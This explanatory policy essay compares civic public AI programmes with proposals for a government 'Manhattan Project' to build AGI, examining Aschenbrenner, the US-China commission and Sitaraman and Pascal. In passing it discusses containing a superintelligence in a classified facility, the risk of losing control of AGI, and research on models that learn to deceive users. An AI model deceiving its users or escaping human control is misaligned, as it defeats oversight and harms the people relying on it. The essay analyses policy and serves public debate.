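# From public AI to state AGI projects: can civic programmes turn into entrants in a national-security race?

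## What is public AI, and how does it differ from a state frontier project?

Public AI is AI infrastructure, or an AI model, that a public body funds, owns or runs for public purposes. Examples include a supercomputer that a ministry buys for university researchers and a language model that public servants train and give away. Some authors also include utility-style regulation of private AI firms. Detailed proposals appeared in 2023 and 2024, mostly from lawyers, technologists and non-profit organisations who worried that a few companies controlled a technology everyone might soon depend on. Since 2024, others have instead asked government for a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence before China does. Both ideas involve government in making AI, and a programme that begins as one could become the other.

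### The technology in brief

Engineers and investors call the layers of supply behind an AI product the "AI stack". In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) count four layers. The bottom layer is hardware, mainly specialised chips. The second is cloud infrastructure, the data centres that hold those chips and rent out their use. The third is data and models. Developers create a model by running a learning algorithm over vast quantities of data, a process they call training. The top layer is applications, which are what people see. In the professors' example, when someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application calls a model on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

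Compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, is expensive. In a white paper on public AI, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) cites a cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 2024. It started with 100,000 Nvidia chips, doubled in size within the year, and cost an estimated several billion dollars. Public computing capacity is tiny by comparison, and public supercomputers must also serve many kinds of research unrelated to generative AI.

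A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time, so a model can lose the label within months. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system at least as good as people at nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence means one far better than people at nearly all of them. "Super Intelligence" has also been the US government's official name for AI of every kind, regardless of capability, since 29 September 2026.

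### What the civic proposals want government to own

As far as its later advocates know, the phrase "public AI" comes from *Build AI by the People, for the People*, a June 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. They wanted government to own models but thought it could leave chips, data centres and most applications in private hands. A single training run then cost upwards of $100 million, which a state could afford far more easily than a university. They rejected the cheaper option of having Washington license models from the big firms, because a buyer gets no detailed view of how a model was made and no control over it.

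The following year, *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) proposed an agency to do this, the "Centers for AI Services", named after the federal body that runs public health insurance. For scale, the paper cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. The agency would build foundation models and offer them to all US consumers at a reasonable price, perhaps with a simple chatbot on top. It could hire contractors for much of the work but would make the design decisions itself: which data to train on, what feedback to give the model in training, and whose interests to put first when limiting harms. Private firms would still operate, but would have to match the public model on price, quality and ethics to win customers. This would be a "public option", a publicly provided service that people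 may choose instead of a private one.

Public AI still has advocates. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that government take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) replied that a public option would do more. It argued that a government that owns stock profits when the companies do, and will be tempted to remove regulations that hinder them.

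Narechania and Sitaraman start lower in the stack, at the cloud, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that layer. Such dominant firms can raise prices, favour their own products over those of customers who depend on them, and make switching costly. Most of the remedies Narechania and Sitaraman propose are rules, such as a duty to serve all customers on equal terms or a ban on owning neighbouring layers of the stack. They would complement these rules with a public cloud and public datasets, which start-ups and researchers could use without relying on the dominant firms. They expect public and private providers to discipline each other. Their evidence that private rivals improve a public service is a 1977 study of Minneapolis, where the city's waste collection became more efficient after private collectors came in. Waste collection is very different from cloud computing, and they claim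 only that a public cloud would increase competition "marginally". They are stricter about ownership than Schneier and Sanders. They do not count it as a true public option if government merely buys time from the same three firms and passes it on to researchers, and they saw that risk in the National AI Research Resource, then a proposed federal scheme.

Another complaint about the market is that it leaves useful work undone. Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024) lists detecting illegal mines, supporting public deliberation, and matching cancer patients to clinical trials. All are underfunded relative to their value to society. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, proposes public goods, public orientation and public use, meaning open resources at every layer, attention to people whom the market overlooks, and priority for applications that serve the public.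 It wants a parallel ecosystem large enough to act as a counterweight to the commercial one, but it asks for less state ownership than the others do. Non-profits and open-source developers would build much of the system, and Tech Brew (2024) reported that Mozilla asked lawmakers for funding, antitrust action, financial incentives and protection for workers.

The broadest scheme comes from the Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that proposes in its white paper public investment at every layer and, eventually, complete public utilities modelled on the BBC or the US Postal Service. It found that no such utilities existed at the time. It defines public AI by universal access, free or at cost, ultimate public control, and the permanence of the goods, which other proposals mostly lack. The network had watched online platforms attract users with free access and then restrict it once investors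 wanted a return, and it feared that private firms could similarly capture AI built with public money. Its safeguards are designed to prevent private enclosure and offer much less protection against capture by another arm of the state.

Critics have attacked the whole idea of public AI. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (June 2026) attacked the columnist Ezra Klein for proposing a government-built model that would compete with OpenAI and other companies. Even the World Economic Forum's explainer *Public AI infrastructure* (2025), which sets out the idea, concedes that the historical parallel is awkward, because governments usually build where the private sector has left a gap, whereas public AI resembles a second railway network alongside the first. This objection is strong against a general-purpose public chatbot but weaker against compute for researchers,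 where there is a gap. Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that even academic and non-profit projects now typically rely on corporate machines.

### Four questions that tell the two apart

A state frontier project is a programme that a government owns, directs or mainly pays for in order to build frontier models or AGI. Such a project need not be secret, serve a military purpose or have a rival. But a government that believed it was close to AGI would have strong reasons to keep the work closed, and the table is based on the assumption that it would.

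| Question | Public AI | State frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns and runs it? | A public body owns or funds it; civil servants, universities or contractors run it | A government owns, directs or mainly pays for it; contractors or private laboratories may run it |
| Who may use it? | Researchers, small firms, public services or everyone, free or at cost | Government first, perhaps only staff with security clearance |
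| To whom does it answer? | Legislators and the public, largely in the open | The executive and its security agencies, with some legislators briefed in private |
| What counts as success? | Wider access, better terms from private firms, work that the market neglects | The highest capability, preferably before anyone else |

Ownership is the least useful way to distinguish public AI from a state frontier project. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, complains that advocates overlook how the United States already pays for computing on a national scale. The Department of Energy funds laboratories that contractors run. UT-Battelle operates Oak Ridge, for example, and Los Alamos, which does nuclear weapons work, has the same kind of arrangement. The word "public" doesn't help much either. The Economic Security Project's *The Global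 Rise of Public AI* (2025) applies "public AI" to government-led efforts in general to build cloud computing, datasets and foundation models in line with national goals, which would include a state race to AGI.

Use is easier to check, because a computing centre has to decide who gets time on its machines, and those decisions leave records. But a single proposal can include both civic and classified uses. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI for research on poverty and disease, and also expect government to meet any superintelligence in "a closed, classified facility".

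Public AI and a state frontier project are both formally accountable to an elected government. Advocates of public AI want more than that, and the Public AI Network suggests independent regulators, citizens' assemblies and a right to contest automated decisions. Sanders and his co-authors acknowledged that political oversight would expose their proposed agency to "shifting political winds", and that a new administration could turn it to other ends. They insisted that public AI must be different but named no rule that would make it so. They also cited nuclear weapons, alongside space telescopes and particle colliders, as proof that federal agencies can run difficult technical projects. The nuclear example supports their claim about competence but not their claim about openness.

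Public AI differs most clearly from a state frontier project in what counts as success, because it need not try for the frontier at all. Sanders and Schneier's favourite example in 2026 is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public researchers trained on appropriately licensed data, using a public supercomputer. They concede that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they value it for its transparency, sustainability and compliance with copyright. Singapore's SEA-LION model serves the languages of Southeast Asia, which also does not require the best model in the world. Schneier and Sanders had already written in 2023 that wider access would be worth some loss of quality and speed.

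One of the civic arguments does, however, favour building frontier models. A public option puts competitive pressure on private firms only where customers would actually switch to it. A school might switch to a public translation tool, but a software company that needs the strongest coding model will not move to one that is two years behind. So anyone who justifies public AI mainly as competition for the leading firms has a reason to keep asking for a better model and more compute. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes two strategies that differ on compute. One seeks independence in compute, with public spending comparable to commercial spending. The other accepts dependence on commercial compute and concentrates on public models and the applications built on them. Bertelsmann Stiftung says its own version of public AI does not seek sovereign control of the stack. A government that fully carried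 out the first strategy would own much of what a frontier project needs, whatever its original intentions.

### Mission drift and its lookalikes

Mission drift is a lasting change in what a programme does or whom it serves, away from the purpose for which it was approved. Temporary emergency work, such as a month of supercomputer time for epidemic modelling, does not count. Drift can be measured only against a founding purpose recorded in a statute, charter or budget. When Schneier and Sanders argued in 2023 that charities could not replace a public option, they gave the private example of OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and in their view had effectively abandoned those origins. A military programme can also drift towards civic use. *Policy 101*, by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, cites ARPANET as a precedent for public AI. The Pentagon's research agency built that network, which laid the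 foundation for the internet.

Several other developments can look like drift, including parallel growth. Suppose a ministry opens a computing centre for university researchers, and five years later the same country has a secret AGI programme. If the centre's machines now train the secret model and the researchers have lost their places, the centre has drifted. If the secret programme has its own building, staff and budget, and the researchers continue as before, this is parallel growth, because the country has changed its policy but the centre has not drifted.

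The harder case is displacement, where a new state programme takes money, chips or engineers from a civic one. The civic programme keeps its charter and purpose but does less and less. Rules about who may use the machines would not prevent this, because displacement doesn't break them; only a protected budget would. Displacement is also difficult to prove, since a civic programme can lose funding for unrelated reasons. The evidence has to show that the money or machines actually moved to the new programme.

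Finally, the centre may have been a military project from the day it opened, publicly labelled as a provider of research access. This is relabelling, since the centre never had a civic mission to drift from. Founding documents and early lists of users may reveal it, though real programmes often have mixed aims from the start. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen count as public AI a language model on which Taiwan's government spent more than $7 million, partly to counter models from mainland China. That model had a geopolitical motive from the outset but is clearly not a frontier project. A rival's name in the founding papers is therefore weak evidence of relabelling, and a record of who received access in the first year, and for what work, is better evidence.

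## What did the 2024 calls for a Manhattan Project for AI propose?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Between June and November 2024, a former OpenAI employee, some allies of Donald Trump and a congressional commission each called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The former employee and the commission wanted to build AGI, while Trump's allies wanted to develop military technology more generally.

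### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. On 4 June 2024 he released a book-length manuscript, "Situational Awareness", which forecasts AGI as early as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), reviewing it two months later for the legal site Lawfare, thought the forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake because he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab biography (2024).

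Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in its chapter *IV. The Project*. He expects the American government to respond to AI much as it did to the coronavirus in spring 2020, when officials played down the threat until very late and Congress then appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks. In his scenario, models keep improving until they automate much office work. Then something frightening happens, perhaps a demonstration that AI can help a novice make a biological weapon, or proof that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading laboratories, and officials conclude that AI is a decisive military technology. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster is built at record speed.

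Aschenbrenner presents the project mainly as a prediction, but he also recommends it, calling it "the only sane one" of the available options. Much of his argument is about theft. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. He doubts that any private company could keep that file from Chinese intelligence, because staff would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and the data centres would need physical protection that only government can provide. He also fears that a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he would rather trust the courts, laws and military customs that already restrain the state. On safety, he argues that competing firms have an incentive to hurry, whereas a single project with a clear lead could delay a training run for three months if its tests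 gave ambiguous results.

The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant early in the uranium programme, and Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that government would run a modern project competently either. He thinks only that start-ups would do worse. That is a reasonable answer to people who would leave superintelligence to the companies, but it doesn't show that the checks he relies on would work inside a secret programme. Even the vice president did not know about the original Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating that, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked out the other checks.

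He expects the laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, rather than be nationalised in the ordinary sense. They would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. He concedes in a footnote that the project would be more private than any earlier American programme for a weapon of mass destruction. Private firms make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

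Aschenbrenner mentions public AI once, when he lists "a public cloud with a few hundred million in compute for academics" among several well-intentioned policies that he considers a category error. In his view, a technology that decides wars needs a defence programme, and wider access for researchers does not address the problem. He therefore does not propose expanding a civic programme. Under his proposal, military uses would remain reserved for government even after the emergency.

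### A draft order with the same name

Six weeks later, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) revealed a draft executive order that Trump could sign if he won the election. The draft promised a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and an immediate review of burdensome regulations. An anonymous source said that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a non-profit led by former Trump officials, had worked on it. The institute replied that the document was not its official position, and Trump's campaign pointed to an earlier statement that only Trump and his authorised staff could announce policy.

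The draft proposed several projects to equip the armed forces with AI, which is an ordinary, if large, purchasing programme, and the Post's account does not mention AGI. Aschenbrenner wanted the government in command because he did not trust the laboratories to restrain themselves, whereas Trump's allies proposed "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The Post expected the main beneficiaries to include Anduril, Palantir and Scale, technology companies that already had Pentagon contracts and whose executives had ties to the Republican Party.

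### The commission's first recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) was the first official body of the three to act. Congress created it in 2000, and its mandate is to report on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). It advises Congress and has no power to spend money or issue orders. On 19 November 2024 it published its annual report, with 32 recommendations. The commissioners had approved the report unanimously (Cleveland, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, 2024).

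The first recommendation asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a newsletter article on AI policy, reports that the recommendation immediately drew the attention of AI policy researchers. The other 31 items in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) cover subjects such as import duties, biotechnology, sanctions and Taiwan. The commission proposed two instruments under the AGI item.

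One proposal was to fund "leading" AI, cloud and data-centre companies by giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with them. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, which makes it risky for a company to put up a building that will take ten years to pay off. A multiyear contract shifts some of that risk to the government. The commission named no sum, and Reuters noted that it gave no specific investment strategy.

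The other was priority over other buyers. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the Pentagon gives its orders one of two ratings, DO or DX. Where delivery dates require it, suppliers must produce DO-rated orders before commercial ones, and DX-rated orders before both, according to the Department of Defense (2022). The rule applies throughout the supply chain, so a manufacturer filling a rated order for servers also gets priority for the parts it needs. Most defence contracts carry a DO rating. Only the secretary of defense can approve a DX rating, and very few programmes have one, according to the National Defense Industrial Association's *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*. The Department of Defense's *List of DX Approved Programs*, an older document, includes ballistic missile defence, national reconnaissance and the presidential helicopters.

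These are all named programmes, but the commission wanted the rating for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could cover chips, cooling equipment or electrical transformers. Suppose a chip company has promised 50,000 processors to a cloud provider and 2,000 to a public university, and then receives a DX order for 40,000. If it cannot make them all on time, the cloud provider and the university both wait. The university's computing centre opens late, even though its programme and rules of access have not changed. This would be displacement, and it could happen even to a centre with a fully protected budget, because its processors would still arrive late.

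A rating has limits as well. It reorders deliveries from companies under American jurisdiction, but cannot make factories in Taiwan produce more.

Two months after publication, commissioners Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver explained the idea in an interview with Axios, *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Kuiken, who had first proposed it to his colleagues, said the programme would have to consist of contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also been contracts with industry.

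The commission's proposal left open several of the questions that separate public AI from a state frontier project. Private companies would run the work, but the commission did not say who would own the resulting system or who could use it. A contract might give the government the weights, a licence to use them, or only a number of hours on the company's machines. The commission specified only what would count as success, which was acquiring AGI before China did. The project would answer mainly to the executive branch and the Pentagon, and Congress would control the funds.

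The programme would therefore be public in the sense that taxpayers would pay for it and officials would set its goal. That is enough to make it a state frontier project, but most advocates of public AI mean much more by "public". Narechania and Sitaraman would not accept even a civic research scheme as a public option if it rented its computing from the dominant firms, and the commission proposed to fund "leading" companies without asking for any public access in return. Kuiken's historical examples don't settle whether the programme would be public either, because the atomic bomb clearly belonged to the government even though contractors did much of the work.

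### What the commission knew about China

The commission's published evidence does not suggest that the United States was losing. According to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter the recommendation belongs to, the United States led in advanced chips, total compute, cloud services and AI models. One estimate put Chinese makers about five years behind in mass production of the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 67% of the world cloud market, against roughly 8% for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind in AI. By June 2024, however, some analysts thought that two Chinese models had reached a similar level to GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best.

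The chapter also describes China's ambitions at length. In 2017 China's government set out to lead the world in AI by 2030, and by one estimate the state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014. But a country can try to lead the AI industry without a crash programme for AGI, and the commission offered no evidence that China had one. Critics quickly noticed that the report, which runs to nearly 800 pages, uses the term AGI only where it recommends racing to build it. They also found technical errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

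The recommendation is also in tension with the chapter's finding that Chinese state direction of technology is inefficient. The commission cites researchers who found that most of Beijing's "guidance funds", which steer public and private capital towards industries such as AI, had fallen short because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management. Large state programmes can succeed, and the chapter credits some in China with real advances, but the commission could have explained why an American one would avoid the same faults.

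Jacob Helberg, a commissioner whom Reuters identified as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, was much more definite than the report. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." By the time Axios spoke to Kuiken and Schriver, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Washington with the strength of its latest model. Kuiken said he had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. Schriver was more worried about complacency than about light regulation. Asked whether people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks "along the way" but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. At an event in May 2025, he said he assumed that China's best work was "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025).

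DeepSeek does support part of this, since Chinese developers were closer to the frontier than many Americans had believed, and a government that waits for certainty may wait too long. But a strong model from a Chinese company is evidence of capability, not of a national race for AGI. The assumption about hidden work is harder to accept as a basis for policy because no evidence could count against it. If spies found no secret programme, that could be taken to mean it was well hidden. American politicians reasoned in a similar way about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, and the "missile gap" they feared turned out to favour the United States.

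USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a later working paper by the commission's staff, describes a different kind of competition. It argues that China gains an advantage by using cheap open models across its manufacturing base and collecting the resulting industrial data. American limits on chips may not stop this, because those models need less computing power to run. If that is right, reaching AGI first would still matter a great deal, but it would not counter this threat.

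### How far the wartime comparison holds

By September 2026 the nuclear analogy was widespread. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, for example, had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) concluded in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the analogy had prevailed over dozens of other comparisons for AI.

Gibbons accepts that the analogy draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. The American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. This supports Aschenbrenner's case against the chief executives but weakens his case for what should replace them, because the nuclear chain of command, his model of a sane one, also ends with a single person. Polls find most Americans uncomfortable with that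 arrangement, and members of Congress have introduced legislation to restrict it.

The Manhattan Project had features that AI mostly lacks, including a defined product. Scientists at the Trinity test in July 1945 could see whether the bomb worked. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, and in the same sentence as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the lower standard and fail the higher one, so Congress would not know when to stop funding the project. Atomic bombs also aren't released to the public, and Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a general capability that users can go on improving.

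The projects also differ in cost. In its peak year the wartime project took about 0.4% of American GDP, a share equal to about $120 billion today. Aschenbrenner expects the AI effort to cost trillions. The government had to pay for the bomb because no investor would have, but *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, observes that capital markets now fund AI on a scale that once required the state. The historian Adam Tooze considers this the decisive difference. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (October 2026), he argued that private greed and financial engineering drive the AI race, and passed on a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that took over the AI laboratories would also inherit their investors' expectations, which could make the programme much harder to stop than a wartime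 laboratory.

In 1942 the army could build secret towns because there was no existing nuclear industry to hide. AI companies already sell their models to the public, buy parts from all over the world and lose staff to other employers. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that their most valuable secrets are badly guarded, and the commission announced the race in a public document. A government could impose secrecy from now on, but it could not take back what its rivals had already learned.

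Finally, the bomb had only one customer, the government. The forum essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that electricity, steel, explosives and computing all became essential to war without a government monopoly, and that the state buys them. AI looks more like electricity in this respect, at least for now. The commission's request for a DX rating reflects the difference, since government needs priority only where it has to compete with other buyers. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence is more dangerous than electricity, and that government never left finished nuclear weapons on the open market. The comparison gets weaker as AI gets closer to what he describes, but it still counts against his claim that a government project is inevitable, because a state can depend heavily on a technology and still choose to regulate it and buy it.

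### Later blueprints and the fate of the recommendation

In 2025 some writers took the idea as given and began asking how such a project would have to work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which cites both the commission and Aschenbrenner, extends the design from the laboratory to its suppliers. Existing data centres contain components that Chinese agents could have tampered with, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. A secure project would therefore need a domestic supply chain, which would take years to build. Anyone trying to win a race would have to choose between starting soon with parts that may be compromised and waiting for secure ones.

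*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers the most extreme arrangement, in which the government directly controls a single project for all American AGI development. Companies could be forced to join, because the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires. Direct control would settle who commands the project, which the commission had left open, though a company forced to accept a contract could still keep some ownership of what it makes.

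*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers what role the army, which ran the original project, could play in a new one. Much as the commission did, the paper links AI research to investment in infrastructure and to multiyear contracts with leading AI companies. It also discusses funding the army's own modernisation through investment vehicles like those of private equity firms. Private investors would then help to finance the state as well as the laboratories, whereas the government funded the original project.

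Some people who worried about superintelligence opposed a government-backed Manhattan Project for AGI. *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) reported that former Google head Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale, publicly opposed the idea in March 2025. The Post had expected Scale to profit from Trump's military projects, so support for defence spending on AI did not necessarily mean support for a state race to AGI.

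Congress did not quickly adopt the commission's idea. It often does not act on the commission's recommendations, according to the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, and in February 2025 Axios reported that it was occupied with the budget. The commission's next set of proposals, issued that November and listed in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), began with a new agency to enforce export controls and sanctions. A few days later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. The White House compared it to the Manhattan Project, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'*.

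Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares the 2024 predictions with events up to 21 May 2026. Most predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but the political predictions had mostly failed so far. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for an AGI project. Aschenbrenner's deadline for the project runs to 2028.

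## How does an argument for public AI become an argument for a government AGI project?

Aschenbrenner started from national security and thought public AI beside the point. In September 2024, less than four months after his manuscript appeared, Vanderbilt University published *The National Security Case for Public AI* by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, two supporters of public AI. Sitaraman, a law professor, had already proposed a public cloud with Tejas Narechania, and Pascal had spent seven years at the White House. They do not call for a race to AGI, but their argument about who should handle dangerous AI needs only a few more assumptions to become a case for a government AGI project.

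### Four reasons for public AI

Sitaraman and Pascal were answering technology executives who warned that restraining American companies would help China. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had written that July that the future of AI would be either democratic, led by America and its allies, or authoritarian. Mark Zuckerberg had cited China to argue against breaking up the big technology companies, and Eric Schmidt had cited it to argue against regulating AI. Sitaraman and Pascal agree that the United States must stay at the cutting edge, but think that depending on a few "national champions" is itself a security risk.

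They want government to build data centres, run its own cloud, organise public data for training and hire many AI specialists. They also want it to regulate private AI companies like utilities. They give four reasons why this would make the country safer.

They begin with innovation. Federal research has produced many technological breakthroughs, and they expect well-funded public AI to produce more. They also worry about depending on suppliers who can dictate terms. Elon Musk acknowledged withholding his Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a war. A government with its own AI could turn down a bad contract and do the work itself. They add that this would put pressure on private suppliers even if only government could use the public system. This is a large concession, because a public option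 is supposed to be something people can choose, yet their argument would count a system reserved for government agencies as public AI.

The next category is public goods, which benefit society but offer investors too little return. The examples include research on poverty, climate change and disease, as well as national and homeland security. Economists have long treated defence as a public good, but including it here creates a practical problem. If Congress approved a programme to supply "public goods", officials could move its machines from disease research to military planning without departing from the programme's stated purpose, so nobody could use the statute to prove mission drift.

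Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that government is more likely than Silicon Valley to build AI that protects rights and democracy. Technology companies have collected vast amounts of personal data and failed to protect children on social media, and some obey authoritarian governments in order to keep access to foreign markets. Sitaraman and Pascal admit that the federal government also has a poor record, including surveillance of civil rights leaders and bulk data collection, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public AI programme.

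### Who should meet a dangerous system first?

Sitaraman and Pascal's last reason concerns high-risk activities, starting with AI safety research, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. They call safety a public good in which companies invest far too little. They consider an existential catastrophe remote, but not remote enough for government to ignore, so they want government at the cutting edge of safety research. They say government needs its own AI capabilities for this, which public employees and independent non-profit researchers could use to "build frontier models and conduct safety testing".

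They then turn from research to custody. If AI does develop dangerous or unexpected abilities, they think public-sector developers and national security professionals should probably encounter it before corporate engineers do. They argue that government would probably keep a superintelligence in a closed, classified facility, which could help contain it, while companies have a commercial incentive to release a system before testing it enough. They add that government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets.

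The two paragraphs describe very different institutions. A classified facility would exclude most of the independent researchers Sitaraman and Pascal had just invited in, unless those researchers got security clearances. It would also weaken the accountability that is supposed to make public employees a better choice. In a footnote, they expect accountability to come from political appointees, congressional oversight and media scrutiny. But journalists cannot inspect a classified laboratory, and legislators usually learn about one in closed session, so secrecy would leave most of the control with the president's appointees.

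### The argument in eight steps

The list below arranges this reasoning as steps towards a government AGI project. Sitaraman and Pascal state or imply every step except the last.

1. *A few private companies control the most capable AI, and the public cannot hold them to account.* This is the starting premise.
2. *Government should therefore own AI capacity itself.* This does not follow without an added premise, since regulation might make companies accountable without any public ownership. The added premise is that AI in government hands would be more accountable.
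3. *Advanced AI may be catastrophically dangerous, and companies spend too little on safety.* This is a new factual premise and does not depend on anything above it.
4. *Government should therefore do safety research at the cutting edge.* This follows if government ought to pay for important work that the market neglects.
5. *Cutting-edge safety research requires government to build frontier models.* This is an added premise, which the authors assert in one sentence and do not defend.
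6. *Government should therefore build frontier models.* This follows if the premise about safety research is true.
7. *If a dangerous system appears, public employees should meet it before anyone else.* This is a separate judgement, for which the authors give the reasons above.
8. *The state should therefore build the frontier model first.* This does not follow without further premises: that government cannot meet the system first in any other way, that it could actually win, and that arriving first is worth the risks of hurrying.

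The premise about accountability was still in dispute two years later. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a blog post about proposals for government to own shares in AI companies, accepts that public ownership would bring strong bureaucratic oversight but doubts that this is the same as democratic control, because a small group of government experts might make complicated technical decisions without much transparency. The post suggests comparing public ownership with detailed regulation of private companies, rather than with no regulation. This objection is much weaker against a public cloud for universities, whose managers can publish who used it and for what, than against a classified laboratory.

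The premise that safety researchers must build frontier models is partly true. For example, a researcher who wants to know when a model learned to deceive its users may need the training data and copies of the model saved at earlier stages, as well as the finished model. She may also want to train it again with something changed. A company can refuse all of this, but a government that had built the model would not need a company's permission.

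But a government could also require companies to cooperate. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that policymakers make companies disclose certain severe risks to government, particularly those from models they use only internally. Disclosure gives researchers much less than full access does, but a law could require access too. Researchers can also study many safety questions on smaller models, which cost far less to train.

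Glenn Lockwood, the supercomputing writer, annotated the Vanderbilt paper almost line by line. Lockwood points out that the leading models will remain proprietary unless government prevents it, so government researchers will need the companies' help to make any practical difference to safety. This is a good objection even if government builds its own frontier model, because that model might behave differently from OpenAI's, and tests on it would not show that OpenAI's was safe. Lockwood also thinks it is hopeless to compete with the largest AI companies just to have models that researchers can inspect deeply.

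The word "first" is the most problematic part of the argument. Safety researchers need to be near the frontier, and a model that matches the best private one six months later might serve them well. But if public employees must encounter a dangerous system before corporate engineers do, they need to be ahead of every private laboratory. That aim is much more expensive, and it requires a race that the research did not. Sitaraman and Pascal move from one aim to the other without noting the change.

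"First" here also means ahead of American companies. Instead of outrunning those companies, the government could slow them down or place its own staff in their laboratories. In 2026 Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, so government can evidently act on a private model without building a rival. A delayed release doesn't fully address the concern about companies getting there first, because the company's engineers have already worked with the model by then.

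None of these options works against a foreign laboratory. If "first" comes to mean "before China", regulation cannot put the United States first, and building faster becomes the obvious answer. The commission made this argument two months later. Sitaraman and Pascal do not extend their point about superintelligence to China, but in a security paper they give competition with China as their first reason for caring about AI, so readers could easily make the connection.

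### What Sitaraman and Pascal did not ask for

Their regulatory proposals would make a crash programme harder. They suggest separating chip makers, cloud providers and model developers, so that none can use its power in one market to dominate another. A government that had recently forced these businesses apart would have to reverse its own policy to create the joint venture Aschenbrenner expected. They also propose a duty to serve all customers without favouritism. A DX rating, which puts military orders ahead of all others, is a legal exception to that kind of neutrality.

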